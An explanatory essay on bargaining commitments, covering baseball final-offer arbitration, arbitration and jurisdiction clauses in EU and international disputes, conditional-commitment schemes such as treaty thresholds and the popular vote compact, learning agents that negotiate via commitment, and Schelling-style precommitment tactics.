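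If Skubal and the Tigers had followed the theory exactly, the $13 million gap between their figures would imply that their uncertainty about the arbitrators' likely figure had a standard deviation of about $5 million. That is plausible, because the precedents were far apart. The highest salary for a pitcher in the arbitration system was $19.75 million, set in 2015, while the outfielder Juan Soto received $31 million in 2024. By contrast, the Cincinnati catcher Tyler Stephenson asked for $6.8 million and his club offered $6.55 million, which would imply a standard deviation of only $100,000.

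The panel chose Skubal's $32 million. Players won eight of the twelve cases that went to a decision (AP, 2026), and the other six players in the exchange evidently settled afterward. Little was at stake in some hearings. For example, the Atlanta pitcher Dylan Lee won $2.2 million instead of $2 million, according to theScore's *2026 Major League Baseball Salary Arbitration Winners and Losers* (2026).

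Players' eight wins in twelve cases are weak evidence that the panels favoured them, since a fair coin gives at least eight heads in twelve tosses about 19 percent of the time. Since 1974, owners have won more often, with 362 wins to the players' 278. Players may have asked for too much, or the clubs may have been more cautious, but we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

### "File and trial"

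Many clubs follow a rule known as "file and trial", which the arbitration system does not require. They announce that once they have exchanged figures with a player, they will stop negotiating over a one-year salary and let the arbitrators decide. This commitment changes the bargaining that comes before the exchange.

A club has a good reason to refuse to negotiate after the two sides exchange figures. Suppose the player and the club usually settled at the midpoint after the exchange. A player who filed for an extra million would then raise his settlement by half a million, so extreme demands would be rewarded as they are under conventional arbitration. The threat of a hearing would restrain him only if he thought the club might go through with it. Refusing to talk ensures that a high figure carries the risk of losing. The policy also makes the January deadline the last chance for an ordinary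 deal, which puts pressure on players who dread a hearing.

"File and trial" rules out bargaining after the two sides exchange figures, when both may prefer a quick compromise to a hearing where the club must argue, in front of its own player, that he is worth less than he thinks. The experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues suggests that this drawback could be large, since bargaining after the exchange led to far fewer disputes than bargaining that ended before it. Professionals who know the deadline months ahead may cope better than the experiment's subjects did, and the great majority of players do settle in time.

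A club can make its threat not to settle after the deadline believable because it deals with new players every year. If it compromises with one, the next player's agent will expect the same, so going to a hearing over a $200,000 gap can be worth more than $200,000 to the club. A player goes through arbitration only a few times in his career, so he has much less chance to build such a reputation. Clubs commonly make an exception for multi-year contracts, which lets them settle after the deadline without openly abandoning the policy.

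## Why agree on an arbitrator before there is a dispute?

A baseball club that disagrees with a player over his salary can't refuse arbitration, because the league and the players' union agreed to it before anyone knew which players would need it. Many commercial contracts also contain an arbitration clause, which is an agreement to send future disputes to a named procedure. A jurisdiction clause names a court instead. Both clauses bind the parties before either knows which of them will later want to get out of the agreement.

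### Before and after a dispute

Suppose a supplier and a customer sign a five-year contract. If they have a dispute, a court case will cost each of them $20,000, and arbitration will cost each $5,000. The court is also slow, which helps whichever party is holding the disputed money. Compared with an arbitrator's award, the delay shifts $30,000 to that party from the other, and each is equally likely to be the one holding the money. The table shows what each can expect if a dispute arises, relative to the arbitrator's award.

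| | Court | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Either party, before the dispute | −$20,000 | −$5,000 |
| The party that delay helps, after it | +$10,000 | −$5,000 |
| The party that delay hurts, after it | −$50,000 | −$5,000 |

Both parties prefer arbitration before a dispute, but once one arises, the party that benefits from delay would rather go to court. The other could pay it to arbitrate, and any payment between $15,000 and $45,000 would leave both better off. However, they would have to haggle over the amount when they are already on bad terms, which makes choosing a procedure a claiming problem too.

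The economist Steven Shavell distinguished agreements made before a dispute from those made afterwards in *Alternative Dispute Resolution: An Economic Analysis* (1995). He concluded that the first kind make the parties better off, so the law should ordinarily enforce them. He was less sure about agreements made afterwards, partly because the parties ignore how such agreements affect behaviour before the dispute. For example, drivers may take less care if they know they can settle accidents cheaply. He saw no general case for public support of either kind.

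Fisher argues in *Law and Economics of Alternative Dispute Resolution* that agreeing on an arbitrator early can also improve how people carry out the contract. A builder who knows that an engineer will judge any complaint about the concrete has more reason to pour it properly than one who expects a judge who can't tell good concrete from bad. Both sides can also decide in advance which records to keep. Fisher points out that parties can still agree on an arbitrator after a dispute arises, even if they disagree sharply about who is right, since each may expect to win before a competent one.

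Agreements to arbitrate seem to be rare once a dispute has arisen. *Out of the Frying Pan, Into the Fire* (Maltby, 2003) gives figures from the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider, for 2001. Only 69 of the association's 1,148 employment arbitrations, or 6 percent, came from agreements made after the dispute arose. Among disputes between businesses, the share was 9 percent. Maltby also asked employers' lawyers why they refuse such agreements, and 95 percent said they would not arbitrate a case they could get a court to dismiss without a trial.

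These percentages count only arbitrations that took place, and parties who already have a clause don't need a second agreement, so the percentages don't measure how often parties without a clause manage to agree on arbitration. When those parties don't agree, the reason may also not be strategic. The American Arbitration Association's *Choosing Arbitration After Conflict Arises* (2026) acknowledges that a party with an advantage in court has little incentive to agree, but says that most often neither party suggests arbitration.

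### The race to a slow court

If the parties have not agreed where to resolve a dispute, each may rush to file in the court it prefers. Under European rules dating from 1968, when the same dispute reaches courts in two countries, the second court must wait until the first has decided whether it has the authority to hear the case. The rule prevents contradictory judgments, but it also gives a strong advantage to the party that files first.

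A company that expects to be sued can sue first, in a slow court, for a declaration that it has done nothing wrong. Lawyers call this a torpedo, or an "Italian torpedo" when the court is in Italy. *ECJ Restores Torpedo Power* (Véron, 2004) describes its use in patent cases. A company accused of copying an invention could freeze proceedings elsewhere for two or three years by filing in Belgium or Italy, even if it had no reasonable hope that the court would accept the case. French courts twice refused to wait, and Belgian courts, annoyed at litigants who exploited their slowness, began rejecting such cases quickly.

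For years, jurisdiction clauses failed to prevent the race to court, although they should have. Gasser, an Austrian company, sold children's clothes to MISAT, a company in Rome. In April 2000 MISAT sued in Rome for a declaration that the contract had ended and that MISAT had not broken it. In December Gasser sued in Austria over unpaid invoices. It relied on a clause printed on the invoices that named the local Austrian courts, but MISAT denied having agreed to it.

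In *Gasser* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled that the Austrian court had to wait for the court in Rome, which had received the case first, to rule on its own jurisdiction. This held even if the clause choosing the Austrian court was valid. The British government had warned that debtors would sue first in slow courts to delay payment, and proposed an exception for claims brought in bad faith. The judges replied that the rule depended only on which court received the case first, that the countries had agreed to trust one another's courts, and that neither delaying tactics nor generally slow courts justified an exception.

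Someone has to decide whether a disputed clause exists, and the judges' rule that the first court to get the case decides is at least clear. But under that rule, a creditor who asks for payment before suing gives the debtor time to file in Rome, so it is safer to sue first and negotiate later. This is the same first-mover pressure that made Ann and Ben hurry to bind themselves.

### Priority for the named court

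The EU changed the rule with *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as the recast Brussels Regulation, which has applied since January 2015. Under Article 31(2), if a clause gives one court exclusive jurisdiction and a party has brought the case there, every other EU court must pause its proceedings until the named court declares that it has no jurisdiction under the clause. If the named court accepts the case, the others must drop it.

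MISAT could still have filed in Rome eight months before Gasser filed in Austria. But once Gasser filed, if its clause was exclusive, the Roman court would have had to stop, and the Austrian court would have decided whether the words on the invoices amounted to an agreement. The Austrian court would not have had to wait for the Roman court to stop.

The new rule removes most of the reward for filing first, but it has gaps. If the parties have signed conflicting exclusive clauses, the European Union regulation again gives priority to the court that received the case first. Bergson, in *The death of the torpedo action*, asks what a party must show before a court not named in the clause has to stop. If a bare assertion were enough, someone could invent a clause to stall a proper lawsuit. If the court required full proof, it would hold the hearing that the rule is meant to leave to the named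 court.

The rule also can't help parties who never signed a contract. A company that copies a patented invention usually has no agreement with the patent's owner. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2025) records complaints from some governments that the regulation's patent rules still allow torpedoes.

### Why arbitrators don't get the same priority

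Article 31(2) protects only courts, because the regulation excludes arbitration. If a contract requires arbitration in Paris and one party sues in Rome, the Roman court need not stop merely because the arbitration has begun. It can send the parties to arbitration or examine under its own national law whether the arbitration clause is valid.

Suppose the Roman court finds the clause invalid and decides the case. Courts in other EU countries don't have to accept its ruling on the clause, but they may have to enforce its judgment on the dispute itself. The arbitrators may already have reached the opposite result. The regulation gives precedence to the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on enforcing arbitration awards, but has no rule on whether the court or the arbitrators should go first.

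This problem arose after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. Spain won a judgment in its own courts against the ship's insurer. The insurer had already obtained an award from an arbitrator in London and an English judgment confirming it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a judgment confirming an award can block a conflicting judgment from another EU country only if a court could have reached the same result under EU rules. The European Commission suggests that a future revision could include a clear priority rule for arbitration. According to the Asser Institute's *European Commission publishes long-awaited report on Brussels I bis Regulation*, the Commission will start a formal review that covers the exclusion of arbitration.

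### Four ways out, and how the law closes them

Arbitration clauses rely on other protections, several of which are in the United Nations' model arbitration law of 1985. More than 80 countries have used this law as a template. Suppose the customer in the five-year contract owes money and wants to avoid the arbitration it agreed to.

The buyer might first argue that the supplier lied to get the contract signed, so the whole contract is void, and the arbitration clause with it. The law treats the clause as a separate agreement, so it normally survives an attack on the rest of the contract. In 2007 Britain's highest court sent shipowners to arbitration even though they said their contracts had been obtained through bribery. To avoid arbitration, the owners would have needed an objection to the clause itself, such as a claim that their signatures were forged. Without this rule, anyone could escape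 arbitration by alleging fraud, which is the kind of dispute the clause is supposed to cover.

The customer might next say that the arbitrators have no authority over this dispute. The arbitrators can rule on that themselves, so the objection doesn't automatically move the case to court. A court can usually review their ruling, since otherwise people could appoint themselves arbitrators over a party that had never agreed to arbitration.

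The customer might then refuse to choose an arbitrator. In a panel of three, each party usually picks one and those two pick the third. Under the model law, if the customer doesn't choose within 30 days of being asked, a court or other named authority chooses for it. The arbitrators can then hear the evidence and make an award without the customer present.

Finally, the customer might lose and refuse to pay. Under the New York Convention, which more than 170 countries have joined, the supplier can ask a court in any member country where the customer has property to enforce the award. The court can't reconsider whether the arbitrators decided correctly. It can refuse enforcement only on limited grounds, such as an invalid arbitration clause, a party that never received proper notice, or a conflict with the country's basic public policy. The convention also requires courts to send parties to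 arbitration when they have a valid clause.

These rules make the clause a strong commitment for a company with bank accounts in several countries. They work less well against a party whose property courts cannot seize, or a government that no court can compel.

### Iran's security account

The agreement that freed the American hostages in 1981 also created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal to hear claims by each country's citizens against the other's government. The United States agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts, so American companies had to give up the Iranian assets they had frozen through those courts. The companies needed some assurance that Iran would pay if it lost at the tribunal.

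The account that secured the tribunal's awards gave them that assurance. Under the terms published by the Government of Algeria, as banks in the United States released Iranian deposits, half the money went to Iran and half into the account, until the account held $1 billion. Iran had to top up the account whenever its balance fell below $500 million, until every award was satisfied. Each government appointed three of the nine arbitrators, and those six chose the other three. If they could not agree, the tribunal's rules let an outside authority choose.

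The tribunal has awarded more than $2.5 billion to American claimants, far more than the account held at the start. Iran kept the account above the $500 million minimum for about a decade, but the balance fell below it in late 1992 and Iran did not restore it. In 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its promise. By then the tribunal had dealt with most of the private claims.

The money already in the account was reliable because Iran could not take it back. The duty to add more was an ordinary government promise, which Iran eventually stopped keeping. Iran may have kept the promise for as long as it did because it had large claims of its own before the tribunal.

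The two governments created the tribunal after the private claims had arisen, which shows that enemies can agree to arbitrate an existing dispute if the deal includes other things they badly want. But the later dispute over topping up the account reached the arbitrators because both governments had agreed in advance to send them disputes about the deal itself.

### China stays away

Countries that join the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea agree in advance to compulsory procedures for many disputes. China joined in 1996. When the Philippines started an arbitration in January 2013 over rights in the South China Sea, China refused to take part.

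The arbitration went ahead without China's participation. China named no arbitrator, so the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea named one for it, along with the three arbitrators whom China and the Philippines were supposed to choose together. China published a paper arguing that the arbitrators had no authority, partly because it had formally excluded disputes over sea boundaries. The arbitrators treated the paper as an objection and ruled in 2015 that they could hear some of the claims. In July 2016 they held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea.

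China called the award null and void and has not complied with it. The Philippines had no security account to draw on, and no court could order Chinese ships to leave. The Philippines and its allies can still cite the award, which may matter in later negotiations. But a clause that lets arbitrators decide a case without the loser's cooperation is a much weaker commitment when the loser must cooperate to carry out the decision.

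### Appeals into the void

The weak point of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) dispute system was the appointment of appeal judges. WTO members agree in advance to submit trade disputes to panels, and the losing government can appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven, three of whom hear each case. If the parties can't agree on who will sit on a panel, the WTO's director-general can appoint its members. But every WTO member must consent to a new appointment to the Appellate Body.

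The United States complained that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal, and its last member left in November 2020. A panel's ruling doesn't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case to the EU over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

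A group that included the EU and China responded in 2020 with a substitute, promising to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators from a standing list. These governments signed before they knew whether they would win or lose their next case, as in Shavell's argument. A government that has just lost has much less reason to sign. Britain joined in 2025, but the United States has stayed out. By mid-2025 it had blocked the proposal to fill the empty seats more than 85 times and was still doing so.

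### Who writes the clause?

The case for agreeing early assumes that both parties are equally uncertain. An employer may deal with hundreds of disputes and a new employee with none, and the employer usually writes the contract. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example writes a clause naming an arbitrator who will favour the supplier by $20,000. The customer can then expect to lose $25,000 in arbitration, compared with $20,000 in court. A customer who understood this would refuse to sign, but many people sign without knowing it.

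*Questions About the Efficiency of Employment Arbitration Agreements* (Bodie 2004) develops this objection to Shavell and concludes that people choose better after a dispute has arisen. To judge whether to arbitrate, an employee has to multiply the chance of winning by the likely award, subtract the costs, and compare the result with the same calculation for a court case. After a dispute arises, the employee can at least estimate these numbers. On the first day of a job, the employee doesn't know whether there will be a dispute or what it will be about, and may assume that nothing will go wrong.

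Some laws take account of this. The priority rule in the European Union regulation doesn't apply when a consumer, an employee or an insured person sues and the regulation's protective rules make the clause invalid. Since 2022, American law has let people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court despite an earlier arbitration clause.

A general ban on early clauses could backfire, though, because an employer would then arbitrate only the cases in which it expected to gain. Maltby, a civil-liberties lawyer who also sat on the American Arbitration Association's board, cites a 1995 survey in which lawyers wanted at least $60,000 in provable damages before they would take an employee's case. Someone with a smaller claim might have neither a lawyer nor an arbitrator. Maltby would keep early agreements but make them voluntary. Employees would choose after they had started work, and their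 choice would be kept in a file that their managers couldn't see.

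## How do promises of the form "I will if you will" bind several parties at once?

An arbitration clause between two companies takes effect once both have signed the contract. Binding dozens of governments, states or donors is harder, because one of them has to sign first without knowing whether the rest will follow. A conditional commitment lets a party promise to act only if enough others do.

Suppose two towns, A and B, share a polluted lake. A treatment plant costs the town that builds it 3 and is worth 2 to each town. The table shows what each town gains or loses, with A's result first.

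| | B builds | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does nothing** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the trade at a price of 70, and the same remedy works. If A promised unconditionally to build, B would do better by doing nothing. If A instead promises to build only if B builds, B gets 1 by building and 0 by doing nothing, so B builds.

Suppose both towns make the conditional promise. They can keep their word by both building, or by both doing nothing forever, each waiting for the other. Matching promises therefore need a rule for choosing between these outcomes, and the useful one is that both towns must build if the promises allow it. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) also examined the opposite rule, which requires only the least that the promises allow. Under that rule, if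 the promises rise in steps, nobody contributes anything in any equilibrium.

### Treaties with a threshold

Many treaties avoid the waiting problem by stating how many members they need before they take effect. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so neither a group of small countries nor a handful of large polluters could start it alone. China and the United States, which together produced about 38 percent of emissions, joined in September 2016. Membership passed both thresholds in early October, and the agreement took effect on 4 November.

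A government that joined early ran little risk of being bound alone, but the agreement required little of it. The threshold applied to joining the agreement, not to cutting emissions. Each country chooses its own emissions target and has no legal duty to reach it. Few of these targets depend on what other countries do, and *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) argues that most of the conditions are too vague to matter.

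The Paris Agreement's membership threshold applied only once, when the treaty entered into force. Under general treaty law, a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership later falls below the number it needed to start. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the remaining members were still bound.

### Forty-eight votes short

Some American states have agreed to change how they help elect the president once enough states join them. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins in that state. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give their votes to the winner of the national popular vote instead, but only once they together hold at least 270, which is enough to decide the election whatever the other states do.

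By 4 December 2026, eighteen states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, had joined the compact (Kaback, *Is this the end of the Electoral College?*, 2026). It needed 48 more votes to take effect. Virginia was the latest to join, in April (Michigan Public, *Virginia joins a national effort*, 2026).

Virginia risked little by signing, because it keeps its old rules until the compact's members together hold 270 electoral votes. If it had promised unconditionally to support the winner of the national popular vote, its 13 votes could have gone to a candidate its own voters had rejected, while states that leaned the other way kept giving theirs to the candidate who won there.

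The compact applies to an election only if its members hold 270 electoral votes on 20 July of that year, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. A state can leave, but if it leaves in the last six months of a president's term, it remains bound until the next president is in office. Without that rule, a state whose voters preferred the loser of the national vote could quit after the election. This is another case of the delivery problem, and the rule protects the other members from it.

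The next states to sign have more to consider than Virginia did. National Popular Vote (2026), which campaigns for the compact, reports that in November 2026 Democrats won full control of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona, which together have 61 electoral votes. If no other state joins, the compact needs at least four of these five, including Pennsylvania and Michigan, to take effect. If those two and Arizona joined, the total would be 267 electoral votes, and either Wisconsin or Nevada could then bring the compact into effect by joining.

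All five are swing states, so presidential candidates court them under the present system. The Center for American Progress (2026), which supports the compact, calls their fear of losing influence reasonable, but points out that Colorado and Ohio have already stopped being battlegrounds. Party control doesn't guarantee that a state will join. Nevada's Democratic governor vetoed the compact in 2019, saying it could reduce the role of small states. A conditional promise removes the risk of acting alone, which gives no reason to join to a state that wants the whole plan to fail.

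Others may doubt that the promise will hold. Time (2026) expects legal challenges if the compact reaches its threshold, so a state can't be sure that the compact it signs will survive in court.

### Money back if the target is missed

Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter charge a project's backers only if pledges reach a target by a deadline. Suppose ten households want a street light that costs $600 and is worth $100 to each of them. The organiser asks each for $60 and goes ahead only if all ten pledge. A household that pledges gains $40 if all the others pledge too and pays nothing otherwise.

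This arrangement lets one household block the street light by refusing to pledge. The organiser could approach twelve households and still require only ten pledges, so that two could refuse without stopping the project. But then each household has a reason to refuse and hope that ten others will pay. The same problem arises in climate treaties whose thresholds allow some countries to refuse.

A refund also gives people no reason to pledge if they expect the project to fail. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that, if the target is missed, the organiser should pay a bonus to everyone who pledged. If the project needs all ten households and the bonus is $5, a household that pledges gets $40 if the others all pledge and $5 if they don't. It gets nothing if it refuses. Pledging is better in both cases, so if every household sees this, they all pledge and the organiser never has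 to pay the bonus.

In a fundraiser for Ukraine, each donor chose an amount X and promised to give X euros if at least X people promised at least that much. A promise of €100, for example, needed at least 100 people promising €100 or more. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) reports that the fundraiser raised over €60,000. Oechssler, who helped run it, presents it as evidence that the idea works in the field on a small scale. There was apparently no ordinary appeal to compare it with, so the condition may not have been the reason people gave.

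### The largest combination that fits every promise

In most real bargains, parties can choose how much to do, not just whether to act. Under the Conditional Commitment Mechanism, each party submits a schedule stating how much it will do for each level of effort by the others. A party can't promise to do less when the others do more. The mechanism then sets everyone's actions at the highest levels consistent with all the schedules.

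Suppose the two towns can now clean the lake by any number of units up to 8. Each unit costs 3 and is worth 2 to each town, so a town loses 1 for every unit it does itself and gains 2 for every unit the other does. They submit these schedules:

- A offers 4 units if B does at least 4, and 8 if B does at least 8.
- B offers 4 units if A does at least 4, and 6 if A does at least 8.

The calculation starts with the highest offers, 8 from A and 6 from B, and reduces any whose condition fails. A's offer of 8 requires 8 from B, so A drops to 4. B's offer of 6 requires 8 from A, so B also drops to 4. Both remaining conditions hold, so each town must do 4 units, and each gains 4. Doing nothing would also fit the schedules, but it is a smaller combination.

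There is always a single largest combination, because no party promises less when the others do more. If two combinations fit every schedule, so does the one made by taking each party's higher figure. Each party's condition still holds, because the others do at least as much as they did in the combination its figure came from.

If B had offered 8 units in return for 8, each town would have done 8 and gained 8. If A had instead agreed to do 8 in return for 6 from B, B's gain would have risen from 4 to 10 while A's stayed at 4. A therefore has a reason to hold out for more, and the towns face the claiming problem again when they choose their schedules.

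Heitzig and colleagues suggest that countries could use the mechanism by passing domestic laws. In their example, one country passes a law to match every two units of worldwide emission cuts with one unit of its own, up to 10. Three others then each pass a law to cut 8 units if the worldwide total is at least 30. Their cuts add up to only 24, but the first country's 10 brings the total to 34, so all four laws take effect without a treaty.

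The promises can also run in a circle. At the 1978 summit in Bonn, leaders agreed on a package of economic concessions after long preparation. Heitzig shows that a few promises would have produced the same package. The United States would cut oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany boosted growth, and Germany would boost growth if Britain cut tariffs. Britain's promise depended on Japan, Japan's on Canada, and Canada's on the United States. Each government could get what it wanted from one country by giving something to another, which no series of two-way swaps would have achieved. This reconstruction relies on hindsight, because the negotiators first had to discover what everyone would accept.

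### Many stable outcomes, including none

Heitzig's theorems apply when each party would rather do less itself and no party is harmed when others do more. The parties must submit binding schedules simultaneously. A combination of contributions can then be an equilibrium if and only if it leaves nobody worse off than if no one had contributed anything extra.

Many combinations pass that test. In the lake example, 4 units each, 8 units each and doing nothing all pass. If B makes no promise, A gains nothing by making one. The largest-combination rule prevents deadlock between matching promises, but it can't make anyone promise.

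Both towns prefer 8 units each to doing nothing, and they could get there by changing their schedules together. Heitzig's main theorem therefore uses a stricter test, which doing nothing fails: no group could change its promises jointly and make all its members better off. The outcomes that pass are exactly those in the core, meaning that no group could do better for all its members by acting on its own while everyone else contributed nothing extra. The core can be empty, although Heitzig proves that it isn't for one broad class of costs and benefits.

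The core may also exclude the outcome with the highest total welfare. In Heitzig's example of three countries with different costs and climate damage, cuts of 9, 4.5 and 6.75 units would maximise their combined welfare. But the first country's welfare would fall from 5.5 to 0 because it would bear so much of the cost, so it would refuse unless the others compensated it.

Simultaneity matters here too, because a conditional promise protects a party from being cheated but can also let whoever commits first demand most of the gains. If A could go first and irrevocably offer 4 units in return for at least 7, B's best reply would be to accept. A would gain 10 and B would gain 1.

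### Do people use conditional promises well?

Conditional promises suit the way most people behave in social dilemmas, which is to cooperate if others do. Li and Noussair (2025), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, call this the most common behaviour in such situations. A binding promise lets people do this without having to guess what the others will do.

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reports a laboratory test of a simple version. Each subject named a number k and promised to contribute if at least k people contributed in total. The largest group consistent with the promises then had to contribute. Subjects contributed significantly more often than in a comparison game with ordinary voluntary giving, both when everyone valued the project equally and knew it, and when their valuations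 differed and were private.

Higher contributions don't mean that everyone contributes. An example in Reischmann (2015), *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, shows why. Suppose five people have $10 each, and every $10 contribution pays $4 to each of the five. Three people name the number 3 and the other two refuse to contribute. The three contributors end up with $12 each and the two refusers with $22 each. A contributor who withdrew would end the arrangement and be left with $10. A refuser who joined would drop to $16. So nobody gains by changing their choice alone, even though the group's total would rise from $80 to $100 if everyone contributed.

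Economists still call this outcome efficient, because moving to full contribution would cost each refuser $2. The theory predicts that repeated play will settle on efficient outcomes like this one, provided people never make a promise that could leave them worse off than they are now. The stable outcomes in Reischmann and Oechssler's experiment fitted that prediction.

In Oechssler's newer version, each person makes two promises per round. They can use one to keep the current arrangement and the other to offer to give more if others do too, so trying for a better deal doesn't put the existing one at risk. According to Oechssler, laboratory tests of conditional contribution have succeeded with groups as large as 15.

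Less structured agreements may do worse. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* examined well-known approaches such as climate pledges and found that they did not lower emissions. This doesn't contradict Reischmann and Oechssler's finding, because a pledge need not be binding or depend on anyone else's. But it suggests that governments shouldn't expect the same success from voluntary promises alone.

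### Agents that learn to commit

Software agents can learn to make such promises by trial and error. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and colleagues divided each round into three stages. Each agent first proposed an action for itself, then saw all the proposals and decided whether to commit to the joint plan. If all committed, they had to carry it out. If any declined, each agent chose its action freely.

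Zhu and colleagues compared their training method with three others. In the first, agents learned independently to maximise their own rewards. In the second, a mediator recommended actions to the agents and was trained to raise their total reward. In the third, agents could sign contracts that transferred rewards between them. Zhu and colleagues' method also taught agents to anticipate how their proposals would affect the others' decisions to commit. Some versions penalised proposals during training if they would leave any agent worse off than it would be without a deal.

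In a prisoner's dilemma, the committing agents learned to cooperate. One version of the mediator came second, and the independent learners and the agents with contracts ended up defecting. In a game on a grid, each agent could gain by advancing towards the other's starting point, but the other would lose twice as much. Only the committing agents learned to stay back.

In a third game, no single-round agreement helped both agents, because one could gain 2 only if the other lost 1. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, and each gained 1 over every two rounds. The method also worked in a public-goods game with up to ten agents when it included the penalty. The agents accepted more than 99 percent of joint plans, although a few still didn't contribute.

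Conditional commitment can evidently help learning agents cooperate, but this evidence comes from small tasks with fairly obvious fair solutions. Heitzig and colleagues had less success when they gave learning agents the more flexible schedules of the Conditional Commitment Mechanism. In a simple climate game, the agents did better than without negotiation but didn't reach the equilibria the theory predicts. Results in a richer simulation of the world economy were mixed, and Heitzig and colleagues blamed the learning algorithm.

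Zhu and colleagues' agents also did not need to judge whether a promise was genuine, because the simulated environment enforced every plan they had all accepted. Agents belonging to rival companies would need an outside enforcer or some other assurance, such as promises conditioned on the other agents' code.

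## What happens when a party binds itself before the procedure opens?

A party can regain the whole advantage of going first by binding itself, in view of the other party, before a sealed procedure opens. Suppose Ann and Ben are going to divide $10 by sealed demands. The day before, in front of Ben, Ann makes an enforceable bet with a friend, agreeing to forfeit $20 if she writes any number except 8. Even if a neutral party runs the procedure flawlessly and nobody opens an envelope early, Ben knows that Ann has written 8, so his best reply is to write 2.

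The two towns with the polluted lake have the same problem, since one could bind itself to a lopsided schedule before the schedules are due. Final-offer arbitration doesn't reward early demands, but a baseball club's "file and trial" policy still commits the club in advance to how it will behave during the procedure.

Secrecy about the result can close part of the gap. Schelling pointed out that staking a reputation works only if outsiders can see both the opening position and the final outcome, so parties who fear a deadlock may agree on secrecy. Ann's friend can't collect on the bet without finding out what she wrote. But besides keeping quiet, the neutral party would have to stop Ann from proving her number to anyone, even if she wanted to, just as a secret ballot stops voters from selling their votes. That is hard when the payment reveals the number, as Ann's $8 would.

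### General Electric's only offer

General Electric made a policy of binding itself in advance, a method critics called Boulwarism. After a strike in 1946, its head of labour relations, Lemuel Boulware, had the company research what its workers wanted, decide what it considered fair, and present that to the unions as its one offer. In a large publicity campaign, the company told employees that it would change the offer if the unions produced new facts, but never because of a strike threat. After telling its whole workforce this, it could hardly give in to a threat without looking dishonest.

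American law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, though neither has to make a concession. In 1964 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that General Electric had broken this duty in its 1960 negotiations, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1969. A firm offer was still lawful by itself, but the court objected to General Electric combining a take-it-or-leave-it offer with publicity so unbending that the company could no longer change its position. This comes close to a legal ban on Schelling's tactic, but the appeal ended nine years after the negotiations, and the Board had no power to impose a better wage.

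A party can also send a negotiator who has no authority to concede. Schelling's example is a government whose position is fixed by statute, when everyone knows the legislature won't meet again in time to change it. Chlaß and Miettinen cite an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in which people bargained through delegates whose incentives the other side could see, and whichever side sent a delegate benefited. Many American courts try to prevent this tactic by requiring each party to bring someone to the settlement conference who has authority to settle. But that person may still have promised the shareholders not to pay more than a certain sum.

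Cooling-off periods change when a commitment takes effect or becomes final. An American union or employer that wants to change an existing labour contract must give 60 days' notice, and may not strike or lock workers out in the meantime. If a strike threatens national health or safety, the president can ask a court to halt it for 80 days. These rules delay a threat without cancelling it, which gives both sides time to back down with dignity or harden their positions. Consumer law goes further by letting buyers undo a commitment they have already made. Shoppers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days.

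### Why human commitments come undone

Even without such rules, people find it difficult to bind themselves. A union needs weeks to stir up its members, and the employer can see this and respond. The commitment is also usually vague. Schelling doubted that anyone could be firmly committed to a wage of $2.07½ when $2.02¼ would look much the same, so bargainers commit to round numbers or principles. The other side can then suggest a different interpretation of the commitment. For example, a union that swore to get $2 an hour might accept less in wages and the rest in benefits that are hard to price.

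Contracts are more exact, but Ben could pay Ann's friend to call off the bet, just as the seller could pay the house buyer's friend. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that buying them all out would cost too much. Courts in many countries also won't enforce gambling debts, or penalties far larger than any loss the other party suffered, so Ann's $20 forfeit might be worthless as a commitment.

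A program that controls money avoids most of these difficulties. It can commit within seconds, to $2.07½ as easily as to $2, and it may leave nobody able to cancel the commitment.

### When both sides try it

If Ann can't be sure that her commitment will hold, she may still want to try. Vincent Crawford built a model of such attempts in 1982, and Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studies a version that is easier to follow. Both parties name demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party's cost of backing down becomes known to both, and each then decides whether to give way. The cost is either nothing or more than the whole sum at stake. (In Crawford's original, each side learns only its own cost.)

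Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10. Each has a 30 percent chance of being stuck with their demand, and each expects the other to ask for $5. Ann considers asking for $9. If she turns out to be free to back down, she loses nothing by trying, because she can still take the $5 that Ben's demand leaves. If she is stuck, there is a 70 percent chance that Ben is free, in which case he takes the remaining $1 and she gets $9. Otherwise they are both stuck and get nothing. Her average when stuck is $6.30, which is more than $5, so she asks for $9. Ben reasons the same way. If both make demands like this, they deadlock whenever both are stuck, which happens 9 percent of the time.

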